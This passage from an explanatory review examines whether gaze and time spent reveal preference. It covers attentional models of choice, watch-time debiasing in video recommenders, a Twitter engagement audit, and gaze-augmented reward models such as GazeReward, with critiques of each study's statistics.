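P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2m/s²))

This gives the following chances of choosing the left snack, assuming that the eyes switch often:

| Share of looking time on the left | Both snacks rated 1 | Both snacks rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
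| One half | 50% | 50% |
| Two thirds | 56% | 76% |
| All of it | 67% | 97% |

The formula implies that when a person dislikes both options, looking longer at one makes them less likely to choose it. If both options have a value of −5, looking left changes x by 0.0002 × (−5 + 1.5), or −0.0007. Krajbich and colleagues left disliked snacks out of the choices, so their data can't test this. If it is true, a developer would need to know whether two answers were good or bad to tell which one a longer look favoured.

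The model predicted the other half of the choices well. Students usually picked the snack they looked at last unless it was much worse than the other. When they had rated both snacks equally, they more often picked the one they had looked at longer, as *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* points out. Students were no more likely than chance to look first at the better snack, and a snack's rating had no significant effect on how long each look lasted. Both findings count against the idea that people simply look longer at what they like.

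Brain imaging offers some support for the model. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that gaze amplified signals of accumulated value in part of the frontal cortex. But Krajbich and colleagues acknowledged that their own results were not enough to show that looking causes choosing.

### Timing a decision by gaze

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) let participants look wherever they wanted and controlled only when they had to answer. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, both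 answers disappeared and the participant had to choose.

Participants chose the target 58.2% of the time in one experiment with 20 people and 55.4% in another with 21. Nobody reported noticing a link between their gaze and the timing.

These figures exclude trials in which the participant did not look at both answers for long enough within three seconds. *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (Falandays and Spivey, 2020) describes an objection by Newell and Le Pelley (2018) that excluding these time-outs could create the effect. Someone who already prefers the other answer may only glance at the target and run out of time.

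Suppose the timing has no effect, and the target is the answer the participant already prefers in 50 of 100 trials. They look for long enough in all 50 of those trials but in only 30 of the other 50, so 20 trials are excluded. They choose the target in half of all 100 trials, but in 50 of the 80 that remain, or 62.5%.

Including the time-outs does shrink the published effects on moral questions:

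| Experiment | Chose the target, without time-outs | Chose the target, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pärnamets and colleagues, 20 people | 58.2% | 53.8% |
| Pärnamets and colleagues, 21 people | 55.4% | 53.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey, 56 people | 62.7% | 52.3% |

When Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment and included the time-outs, they found no effect on moral judgements but did find one on some perceptual judgements. Spivey, who had worked on the original study, and Falandays suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had firmer opinions on the questions, so they selected 36 questions that had split a similar group of students roughly evenly. Their participants chose the target 52.3% of the time. This differed from chance in a simple test (p = 0.007), but only marginally in one that allowed for differences between people and questions (p = 0.087). In the time-outs, participants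 chose the target just 20.2% of the time, which suggests that many had a preference from the start.

Even the remaining two to four percentage points don't show that looking changed anyone's mind, because the computer controlled when people answered, not where they looked. If someone's preference wavers and their gaze follows it, stopping them after a long look at the target will often mean stopping them while they prefer it. *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* applies the same method to perceptual choices, with minimum times of 800 and 200 milliseconds, and has the same ambiguity.

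### Directing attention

Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, steered the attention of 61 people as they looked at two fields of flickering dots. About half of the participants bet on a field and earned more if it contained more dots at the next moment. The others judged which field had more dots on average. Just before the fields appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds on the left, in the centre or on the right. Participants knew that the red dot carried no useful information, but it still drew their eyes.

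People favoured the side where the flash had appeared. When they were betting, moving the flash from one side to the other had the same effect as changing the difference between the fields by 11 dots, when the fields averaged 110 to 150 dots each. When they were judging number, the effect was equivalent to 8 dots. Most of the effect therefore appeared even when people weren't judging value, perhaps because attention makes a field seem to contain more dots.

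The remaining 3 dots (95% interval 1.3 to 4.7) are the evidence that attention adds to value itself. In a second study, the researchers showed the fields one at a time and varied how long each stayed visible, which also affected bets more than judgements of number. But a bet on dots has a known payoff, so it may be a poor guide to how people come to like a picture or an essay.

In experiments with consumer products, directing people's attention has had small effects on their choices. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, cite a meta-analysis in which such manipulations typically raised an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to between 52% and 54%. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on choices with this bias would give an extra reward of 0.08 to 0.16 to the option that got more attention. The attentional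 model, with its fitted θ of 0.3, predicts a much larger effect. In the snack example, looking at one of two snacks rated 5 for two thirds of the time raised its chance of being chosen to 76%.

### Gaze that follows value or the decision

Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that the attentional model overestimates the effect of looking because some of the looking happens after the decision. Their team included Krajbich, who led the work on the original model, and reanalysed earlier snack experiments to test two of the model's predictions.

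In the model, looking has more influence when both options are valuable, as the table of snack choices shows. The model therefore predicts that people are more likely to choose the snack they looked at last when they like both. But in four datasets, this tendency either stayed the same or weakened as the snacks' total value rose.

The model also predicts that when people choose the snack they rated lower, they will have looked at it for an especially long time, because the extra looking has to make up for the lower rating. But across seven datasets, people looked longer at the chosen snack by about the same amount whether or not the choice matched their ratings.

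Zylberberg and colleagues propose instead that gaze has no effect on the decision. In their model, evidence builds up until the person silently commits to an option. Their eyes move to it about 0.35 seconds later on average, and the key press usually comes later still. The eyes jump suddenly in each trial, but the time between the jump and the key press varies, so averaging over many trials produces a smooth rise in gaze toward the chosen option, like the gaze cascade.

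This model fits the choices, the response times and the tendency to choose the last item viewed. It also correctly predicts that people will keep moving their eyes to their choice just after the key press. However, the researchers set the eye-movement delay to match the size of the effects, and their value of 0.35 seconds is long. The delay is about 0.1 seconds in monkeys that report a simple decision with their eyes.

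It also explains where people look when they have to reject an option. Zylberberg and colleagues cite several studies in which people looked more at the item they liked less when the task was to exclude it. Shimojo's participants did the same when they had to pick the less attractive face. In both cases, people looked more at the item they were about to select.

But total looking time predicted choices more strongly than a purely post-decision account allows. In trials where people looked at one snack, then the other, and perhaps back again, a longer first look also made them more likely to choose the first snack. They had probably not yet decided during that first look, so some link between looking and choosing must arise before the decision.

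Early looking could raise an item's value, or a promising item could attract more looking. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, treat each look as a way to gather information. They calculate that a person should look at options whose estimated values are both high and uncertain, since learning more about a clearly bad option is unlikely to change the choice. In this account, gaze partly follows value, but what people learn by looking can still change their minds. Zylberberg and colleagues found that this model got the same two predictions wrong as Krajbich's. A combination of Krajbich's model and their own also got them wrong, and none of the models explains all the data.

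Gaze can predict a decision even when the decision is wrong. In *Reading Decisions from Gaze Direction during Graphics Turing Test of Gait Animation* (Knopp, Auras and colleagues, 2025), nine people watched 643 pairs of videos of walking figures. In each pair, one figure's movements were copied from a real person and the other's were generated by a model. After each pair, which lasted 3.5 seconds, they said which figure had moved more naturally. Their gaze predicted which figure they would pick better than it predicted which was real, and it didn't predict whether their answer was right. For all nine, the figure they looked at last was the best predictor of their answer.

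### Choices between AI-generated images

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, looked for the gaze cascade in the kind of comparison that developers use to train reward models. Thirty people each made 60 choices. For each choice, they saw a text prompt and two realistic images generated from it, pressed an arrow key to pick the one they preferred, and rated their confidence. They had no time limit and no criteria to follow.

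The images came from systems such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Flux. The researchers excluded pairs with obvious defects and randomised which image appeared on the left. People took an average of 11 seconds to choose.

Until about a second before the key press, participants divided their gaze evenly between the images. It then shifted, and at the moment of response about 80% of it was on the image they chose. Over the whole trial, the differences were small:

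| Average per choice | Chosen image | Other image |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | 2.30 s | 2.13 s |
| Fixations | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Revisits | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The 0.17-second difference in dwell time was consistent from person to person, with a standard deviation of about the same size across the 30 participants. But each person's figure is an average over up to 60 choices, and a single choice is much harder to read. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured how much harder by training classifiers to predict which image a person would choose:

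| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First image looked at | About 50% |
| All gaze measures except the last image looked at | 67.6% |
| All gaze measures | 75.1% |
| Last image looked at, alone | 76% |

Each classifier was tested on people whose data was not used to train it, so these figures are more trustworthy than those from the relevance studies that mixed the same readers' recordings across training and test sets. The last image someone looked at, alone, predicted their choice as well as all the gaze measures combined.

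For the 67.6% result, Papadopoulos and colleagues describe leaving out only the location of the last fixation. Dwell time and the number of fixations still include the final second, so the result doesn't establish their conclusion that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial and not just at the end.

A rough calculation suggests that this second could explain the whole difference in dwell time. If the chosen image's share of gaze rises steadily from 50% to 80%, it averages 65%, against 35% for the other image. Someone who looks at the images for the entire second would then spend 0.30 seconds longer on the chosen one. Even someone who looks at them for only 60% of the second would spend 0.18 seconds longer on it, slightly more than the measured difference of 0.17 seconds. Recomputing the totals without the last second or two would show whether the chosen image was already getting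 more gaze before then.

High accuracy in similar studies may have the same cause. In *Enhancing Preference Detection using Eye Movement Cascade and Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Tsaryk and colleagues (2026) predicted choices between pairs of faces from five gaze features, including the time spent on each face in the last 200 milliseconds before the key press. Their best method was right about 65 of the 70 test trials it ranked highest. Many people had probably already decided before those last 200 milliseconds began.

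### Late gaze as a label or an input

If a developer already has a person's stated choice between images, gaze that merely follows that choice adds little information about the images' quality. Suppose an annotator picks the better of two images 75% of the time, and their last look matches their pick 76% of the time, whether or not the pick is right. If they pick the left image, it has a 75% chance of being better, and learning that they also looked at it last doesn't change that.

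Without the stated choice, the last look is a weaker substitute. The image they looked at last is the better one if they picked correctly and looked at their pick, or if they picked wrongly and looked at the other image:

0.75 × 0.76 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.63

A developer who used the last look as the label would therefore be right 63% of the time, compared with 75% for the key press.

The last look could still add information if it matched correct choices more often than wrong ones. Knopp and colleagues found no sign of this, although they studied only nine people judging how natural a movement looked. Earlier gaze might show how a person reached a choice, and how often their eyes switch between the options may indicate their confidence.

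Late gaze is also risky as an input to a reward model. The model would look accurate on recorded choices because late gaze nearly reveals which option the person chose. But when the model later scores new outputs during training, no one is choosing between them, so the late gaze it learned to rely on is missing.

If looking does cause some liking, it also affects the choices people state. Papadopoulos and colleagues randomised which side each answer appeared on, which cancels the effect of position but not of length. If the extra time spent reading a longer answer made people like it slightly more, a reward model trained on their honest choices would learn a small preference for length.

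None of these experiments closely resembles ordinary chatbot use, where a person may read two answers and never choose between them. The user in the example, who spent 40 seconds on the left answer and 15 on the right, may not have been making a choice. Even if they were, a final shift in gaze like the one in the image study would explain only about 0.3 seconds of the 25-second difference.

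## Time spent as a training target in video and social feeds

Video and social media companies have tested time spent as a signal of preference on a far larger scale than any laboratory, by using it to train the systems that choose what billions of people see.

YouTube's recommendations at first relied on clicks. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, the company says it learned in 2011 that people often click on a video without really watching it. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several promising titles and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, the time people spend on a video, and views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube described the result of a similar change to its search engine as "less clicking, more watching".

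YouTube also had a commercial reason. In 2012 it told creators that people watched over 4 billion hours of its videos a month, but that the average household watched several hours of television a day, so the site still had a lot of room to grow.

### Expected watch time

Covington, Adams and Sargin described YouTube's ranking system in a 2016 paper. According to extracts in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017), the system generally ranked videos by a simple function of expected watch time per impression. An impression is one display of a video's title and thumbnail, and counts as zero seconds if the viewer doesn't click. According to the same extracts, the system used watch time because ranking by click rate often promotes "clickbait", deceptive videos that people don't finish.

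To predict watch time, YouTube used a weighted form of logistic regression, a method that normally predicts the probability of a yes-or-no event such as a click. Each impression with a click got a weight equal to its watch time, and each impression without one got a weight of 1. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, show that the model then learns these odds:

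odds = total watch time / number of impressions without a click

People click on only about 1% of impressions, so the denominator of the odds, the number of impressions without a click, is close to the total number of impressions. The odds are therefore close to the average watch time per impression.

Suppose YouTube displays two videos 1,000 times each. Fifty people click on the first, which has a misleading title, and watch for 20 seconds each. Ten people click on the second and watch for 200 seconds each. The odds, calculated as total seconds watched divided by the number of impressions without a click, are 1,000/950, or 1.05, for the first video and 2,000/990, or 2.02, for the second, so the second ranks higher even though it got a fifth as many clicks.

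Apps such as TikTok and Kuaishou play videos automatically in full screen, so there is no click to predict. Zhan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Kuaishou, adapted YouTube's method by counting a view as a "click" if it lasted longer than 60% of all views. Because 40% of views then count as clicks, instead of 1%, the odds are about two thirds too high, and the method has to scale them down.

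### Duration bias and quantiles

Zhan and colleagues found that watch time rose with a video's duration in a sample of more than 20 billion records from Kuaishou. Over 11 months, as Kuaishou tried to increase watch time, its recommendations also shifted towards long videos. A model trained on those recommendations has more long videos in its data, which can strengthen the bias towards them.

According to Meta's *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025), videos over a minute long make up a quarter of Facebook videos from creators with more than 10,000 followers but over half of all watch time. Length may not explain the whole gap, because people may also like the longer videos more, or Facebook may recommend them more often.

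Dividing watch time by duration gives the completion rate, which has the opposite bias, because almost anyone can finish a ten-second clip.

Zhan and colleagues compare each view with other views of videos of similar length. They group the training data by video length, then replace each watch time with its quantile, the share of views in the same group that lasted no longer than that view. A single model learns to predict this quantile from information about the user and the video.

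Suppose 60% of views of 20-second videos last 18 seconds or less, and the other 40% run to the end. Among two-minute videos, 65% of views last 30 seconds or less and 80% last 48 seconds or less. Two people each watch the same pair of videos:

| | 20-second video | Two-minute video | More seconds | Higher completion | Higher quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 s (90%, quantile 0.60) | 48 s (40%, quantile 0.80) | Long | Short | Long |
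| Ben | 20 s (100%, quantile 1.00) | 30 s (25%, quantile 0.65) | Long | Short | Short |

For both Ana and Ben, the long video ranks first by seconds watched and the short one ranks first by completion rate. Only the watch-time quantile ranks a different video first for each of them.

However, every duration group has the same spread of quantiles by construction, so if people really liked two-minute videos more than 20-second ones, the quantiles wouldn't show it.

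Kuaishou ranks videos by predicted watch time in seconds, not by quantile. The method from Zhan and colleagues predicts a quantile for each video, then converts it to seconds using the watch-time distribution for the video's duration group. If two videos have the same predicted quantile, the longer one will usually still rank higher. This suits a company that wants to increase total viewing, and Zhan and colleagues deliberately keep this effect of duration. They want to remove only duration's influence on which videos the system shows. A developer who wanted to measure preference would have to use the quantile without converting it to seconds.

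Zhan and colleagues tested the method on about 135 million views that they had kept out of training. They measured how often a model put two views in the right order of watch time:

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Predicting watch time directly | 68.4% |
| YouTube's method, adapted | 69.4% |
| Quantiles, all durations together | 70.8% |
| Quantiles, 30 duration groups | 71.5% |
| Quantiles, 100 duration groups | 71.2% |

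Predicting quantiles produced most of the improvement, and grouping by duration produced less than a quarter of it. With 100 groups, accuracy falls again because each group has fewer views from which to estimate its distribution.

In a 24-hour live test, in which each method served about 5% of Kuaishou's users, a version with 30 groups raised watch time by 0.75% over direct prediction but did not significantly change likes, follows, shares or comments. The adapted YouTube method raised watch time less, by 0.18%, but it also raised likes by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.5%.

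### Videos that end too soon

Another problem is that everyone who finishes a 20-second video gets the same top score as Ben, a quantile of 1.00, whether they were mildly amused or wanted much more. In *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024) examined data from Kuaishou and WeChat and found that, among videos played to the end, longer ones got likes and forwards more often. Finishing a long video therefore seems to show more interest than finishing a short one, although a long video also gives people more time to like or forward it.

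Zhao and colleagues propose estimating counterfactual watch time, which is how long the person would have watched if the video had been long enough. The log records whichever is shorter, this time or the video's duration. To link the time to interest, they assume that each further second is less rewarding than the last but costs the same in time and effort. If ω is the initial reward per second and c is the cost per second, a person stops after t seconds, when

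ω / (t + 1) = c, so t = ω/c − 1

With c at 0.02, someone with an ω of 1 would watch for 49 seconds and someone with an ω of 2 for 99 seconds. Both would finish a 30-second video, so the log would record the same watch time for each. Their watch times would differ on a two-minute video.

Training treats the watch time of an unfinished view as the length of the person's interest, but treats the watch time of a finished view only as a minimum. Medical researchers do the same with time to relapse when a study ends before a patient has relapsed.

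In eight of nine comparisons, the method ranked pairs of views by watch time correctly more often than the quantile method did. On two public datasets, the quantile method did worse than directly predicting watch time in seconds in five of six comparisons, even though one dataset came from Kuaishou, where the quantile method had originally succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well each method ranked videos by interest. They had no independent record of interest, so they counted a viewer as interested if the viewer finished a short video or watched a longer one past a fixed time. This definition is based on watch time, and it treats all finished short videos alike, which is the assumption they set out to remove. In a week-long live test on a commercial video app, their method raised average watch time by 2.9%, which is a success for the company but isn't evidence that people liked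 the videos more.

Researchers have since produced many variants. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) divides them into methods that correct the logged time for duration and methods that predict the whole distribution of possible watch times. The second kind is useful because an average hides the differences between quick skips, partial views, completions and replays, as *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out.

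Google's latest approach for YouTube Shorts corrects for the viewer as well as the video. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, first predict each reaction, such as finishing or liking a video, from only its duration, the user's habits and the current session. A second part of the model, with access to everything the system knows, then learns what this baseline misses:

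log-odds of a reaction = baseline + advantage

If the baseline model predicts a 70% chance that someone will finish a video and the full model predicts 80%, the video's advantage is the difference in log-odds, 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54. If both models predict 90% for a short clip, its advantage is zero.

The advantage has separate components for how much people watch, how likely they are to react, and whether their reactions are positive. The system leaves out the likelihood of reacting and ranks by the other two, because people also react to things they dislike. In live tests, the model raised Google's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. This gain is better evidence of liking than a rise in watch time would be, but it doesn't show that corrected watch time would be enough by itself, because the model was also trained on likes, dislikes and surveys.

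### Attention that people do not endorse

A person may watch two videos of the same length for the same time, one because they value it and the other because they can't stop. Correcting for video length can't distinguish these cases. In YouTube's own account of its system, an engineer acknowledges that "not all watchtime is equal" and describes staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

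*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that optimizes for engagement to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests may have loved the chips, or they may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

Their mathematical model gives each person an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only what the reflective self wants as the person's real preference. After each item in a feed, there is a probability q that the reflective self is still interested. There is also a probability p that the item tempts the impulsive self, in which case the person moves on to the next item without thinking. Each item is worth v to the reflective self while its interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and the time spent on it could have produced a benefit of W elsewhere. On average,

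items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and it stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. With v at 2 and W at 1, four versions of a feed would compare as follows:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
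| More tempting | 4/5 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 4/5 | 0.85 | 0 (the person quits) | 0 |

A company that sees only the number of items viewed can't distinguish the second feed from the third. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, viewing rises until the person abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only p, the feed that gets the most viewing leaves the person with no net benefit. This holds even if the company cares only about its users' welfare and uses viewing to measure it.

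Temptation isn't always harmful in the model. If more tempting items are also more valuable, viewing and benefit can rise together up to a point. Beyond it, viewing keeps rising while benefit falls. Finding that point requires information besides viewing data.

### An audit of Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether a real feed differs from what its users say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

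The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| Participants' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
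| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political topics only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected overall, which suggests that engagement is at least somewhat related to what they want. But they liked the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen without it. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

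The audit can't show how much of this was due to time, because Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers about what they wanted to see, and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mainly because the re-ranking dropped tweets from the reader's opponents. Hostility towards those opponents, which readers agreed with, stayed about as common.

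### Surveys and return visits

Companies say they no longer rely on engagement alone. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings other viewers would give. YouTube also reports that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

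Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) shows how far behaviour can mislead. The company asked random viewers how well a video matched their interests. Viewers confirmed only 48.3% of the matches that its earlier rules had identified. A small model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. When Meta used the model's predictions in ranking, in a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The new model's inputs were still mostly predictions of behaviour, but using viewers' stated judgements as the training label made the same behavioural data more useful.

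Another reply is that people wouldn't keep coming back to something they regretted. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on public evidence and a workshop with experts from industry and academia. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people more likely to return, and that adding surveys and measures of quality increases this further. In *Retentive Relevance*, from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people whether they would come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers, about 64,000 from 18 countries, predicted next-day return better than engagement did, and better than answers about whether the video was worth the person's time.

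Return visits are weaker evidence of benefit than they seem. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people come back whenever they expect any net benefit, so they would return to the feed worth 1 as well as the feed worth 9. The model also assumes that people correctly judge the value of a visit before they open the app, but someone with a strong habit may not. Next-day return is also a short-term measure.

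The harm may also be limited. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking rarely have large effects on satisfaction, well-being or political polarisation. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the feed's algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months. A feed can keep people looking at material they would rather not see without measurably changing their attitudes.

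All of these systems choose among items that already exist. Creators may make more of whatever a recommender promotes, but the recommender itself can't lengthen a video or make it angrier. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a host who could engineer each chip to make guests eat as many as possible. A language model comes closer to that host because it writes a new answer each time.

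## Predicted gaze in reward models, and how it compares with recorded gaze

During training, a language model writes thousands of new answers that nobody has read, so there is no gaze to record. *Seeing Eye to AI*, by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, presents GazeReward, a method that instead uses a second model to predict how long people would look at each word. The reward model takes the predicted gaze as an extra input, not as the label.

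### How GazeReward works

The prompt and the answer first go through a gaze predictor, whose weights stay frozen. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two predictors. One has 17.5 million parameters and outputs only the total reading time of each word. The other has 125 million parameters, builds on the language model RoBERTa, and outputs five measures, including first fixation duration and the number of fixations.

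A small network called a projector then turns these values into embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens (words or pieces of words). There are two ways to combine the gaze embeddings with the text:

- GazeConcat puts all the gaze embeddings in front of the text embeddings, with a special marker at each end of the gaze part.
- GazeAdd adds each token's gaze embedding to its text embedding, number by number, so the input stays the same length.

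Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained the reward model and the projector together with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They used about 6,600 pairs of answers from OASST1, a dataset in which volunteers ranked chatbot answers, and about 5,900 pairs from HelpSteer2, in which annotators scored answers for helpfulness. For each OASST1 prompt, they used the two answers furthest apart in the ranking.

### Results and sampling error

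The table shows how often each reward model scored the chosen answer higher, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns give the worst and best results among the combinations of gaze measures and methods.

| Dataset | Base model | Without gaze | Worst with gaze | Best with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.9% | 68.9% | 70.2% |
| OASST1 | Llama-3-8B | 65.5% | 68.3% | 71.5% |
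| OASST1 | Mistral-7B | 66.3% | 67.6% | 71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.7% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 57.9% | 62.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral-7B | 54.1% | 56.0% | 58.7% |

Every version with gaze beat its baseline. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe accuracy gains of over 10%, but these are relative. The largest gain in the table is 9.1 percentage points over a baseline of 53.3%, a relative gain of 17%.

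The test sets were small, with 416 pairs for OASST1 and 364 for HelpSteer2. The standard error is 2.3 percentage points for an accuracy of 65.9% on OASST1 and 2.6 points for 53.3% on HelpSteer2. The paper's own margins, such as 0.5 points for the first baseline, are much narrower because they measure only how the three training runs differed on the same test pairs.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on OASST1, the gain of 4.3 points is about 18 pairs. If the two models made unrelated errors, the standard error of this gain would be 3.2 points, so chance could easily explain it. But both models judged the same pairs, which probably makes the true standard error smaller. For example, if exactly one of the two models was right on 20% of the pairs, the standard error would be 2.2 points, about half the gain.

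The 9.1-point gain on HelpSteer2 is 2.5 standard errors even if the errors were unrelated, so it is probably not just luck, although picking the best of six versions after the test inflates the gain somewhat. The similar gains across base models are also encouraging, but they are not independent confirmations because all the models for a dataset were tested on the same pairs.

The baselines were weak, which made them easier to beat. On HelpSteer2, the Llama-3-8B baseline was only 1.3 standard errors better than guessing. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, the Mistral-7B baseline scored 41.2% and the best version with gaze scored 60.5%. This is a relative gain of 47%, but reversing every choice the baseline made would have scored 58.8%.

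### What predicted gaze can add

Suppose one user loves an answer and another hates it. The predictor sees only the text, so it outputs the same reading times for both. If x is the prompt and answer, and f(x) is the predicted gaze, then

P(preferred | x, f(x)) = P(preferred | x)

Predicted gaze is computed from the text, so it adds no information about the preference beyond what the best possible use of the text would give. Recorded gaze can add information, because two people can read the same text differently.

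Predicted gaze is computed from the text, but it could still help a real reward model, which doesn't make the best possible use of the text. For example, if the model were given an answer's word count, which is also computed from the text, it wouldn't have to learn to count from a few thousand examples. Predicted gaze could similarly help by marking long, rare or surprising words.

The predictors also add knowledge from outside the preference data. They learned from recordings of readers' eye movements, with 12 to 84 people per collection, so they contain some information about how people read in general. But RoBERTa had already learned a lot about language before it was trained on eye movements, and some of that knowledge may also reach the reward model through the gaze values.

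The gain may have little to do with reading. GazeConcat makes the input much longer, which gives the reward model more computation for each answer. The projector also uses dropout, which randomly sets some of its values to zero during training and might reduce overfitting to a small dataset. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues acknowledge that their models have slightly more parameters than the baselines, but the projector has only 0.53 million, less than a hundredth of a percent of an 8-billion-parameter model, so the extra parameters alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

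The RoBERTa-based predictor assigns a word's gaze values to its first token and zero to the rest, which shows the reward model where words begin. The markers that separate the user's message from the answer also get zeros. Random numbers with zeros in the same positions would mark the same boundaries.

Shuffling the gaze values among the words of each answer and retraining the model would help test these explanations. The gain should disappear if it depends on which words get long looks, and remain if it comes from the added model components. Replacing the gaze values with each word's length and rarity could show whether a gaze predictor adds anything to these simpler measures. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report no such controls and compare each model only with the same model without gaze. Their results show that the gaze values and added components together help, but not that information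 about human attention is the reason.

### The claim that eye tracking is free of bias

Recorded gaze is subject to human biases, such as the position bias that draws people's eyes to the top of a results page. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that eye tracking, unlike questionnaires and annotation, "does not suffer from human biases". They could more defensibly claim that it does not depend on what people say about themselves.

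Predicted gaze avoids some of these biases. The predictor isn't given an answer's position on the screen, and nobody was making a choice, so neither position nor a late shift towards the chosen item can affect it. But length and difficulty still do. Predicted gaze also reflects the habits of the people whose eye movements the predictor was trained on, as noted in the paper's impact statement. GazeReward is also trained on human preference labels, so it inherits any bias in them.

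### Other ways to train with gaze

Kiegeland et al. (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, used eye-tracking data as feedback for DPO to train language models to write text with a particular sentiment. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe this as a way to generate preference datasets. Used this way, gaze affects which text is labeled as better, so any confound in the gaze data directly affects the labels. The abstract of Kiegeland et al. mentions only "eye-tracking data", which could be recorded or predicted.

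Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, used recorded gaze from 38 people to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to recognise grammatical sentences. The training data consisted of 153 pairs, each with a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it. They added a term to the DPO loss:

extra loss = α × similarity × size of the gaze difference

Here α sets the strength of the term, and the similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how alike the model's internal representations of the two sentences are. If people's eyes moved very differently on the two sentences but the model represents them almost identically, the loss is large and training pushes the representations apart.

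This term uses only the size of the gaze difference, so swapping the two sentences' gaze records would leave the loss unchanged. The model learns which sentence is better only from the labels.

Bondar and colleagues also trained a version that kept the similarity term but left out the gaze. They tested every version, without any gaze data, on sentences that resembled the training sentences and on sentences that did not:

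| Training | Accuracy, similar sentences | Accuracy, different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO on text only | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with the similarity term, no gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| DPO with the similarity term and gaze | 80.2% | 79.3% |

About half of the improvement over text-only DPO came from the similarity term without gaze. The other half is better evidence for gaze than GazeReward provides, but multiplying by the gaze difference also changes the term's strength. A control that shuffled the gaze differences among the sentence pairs would have kept that strength the same on average.

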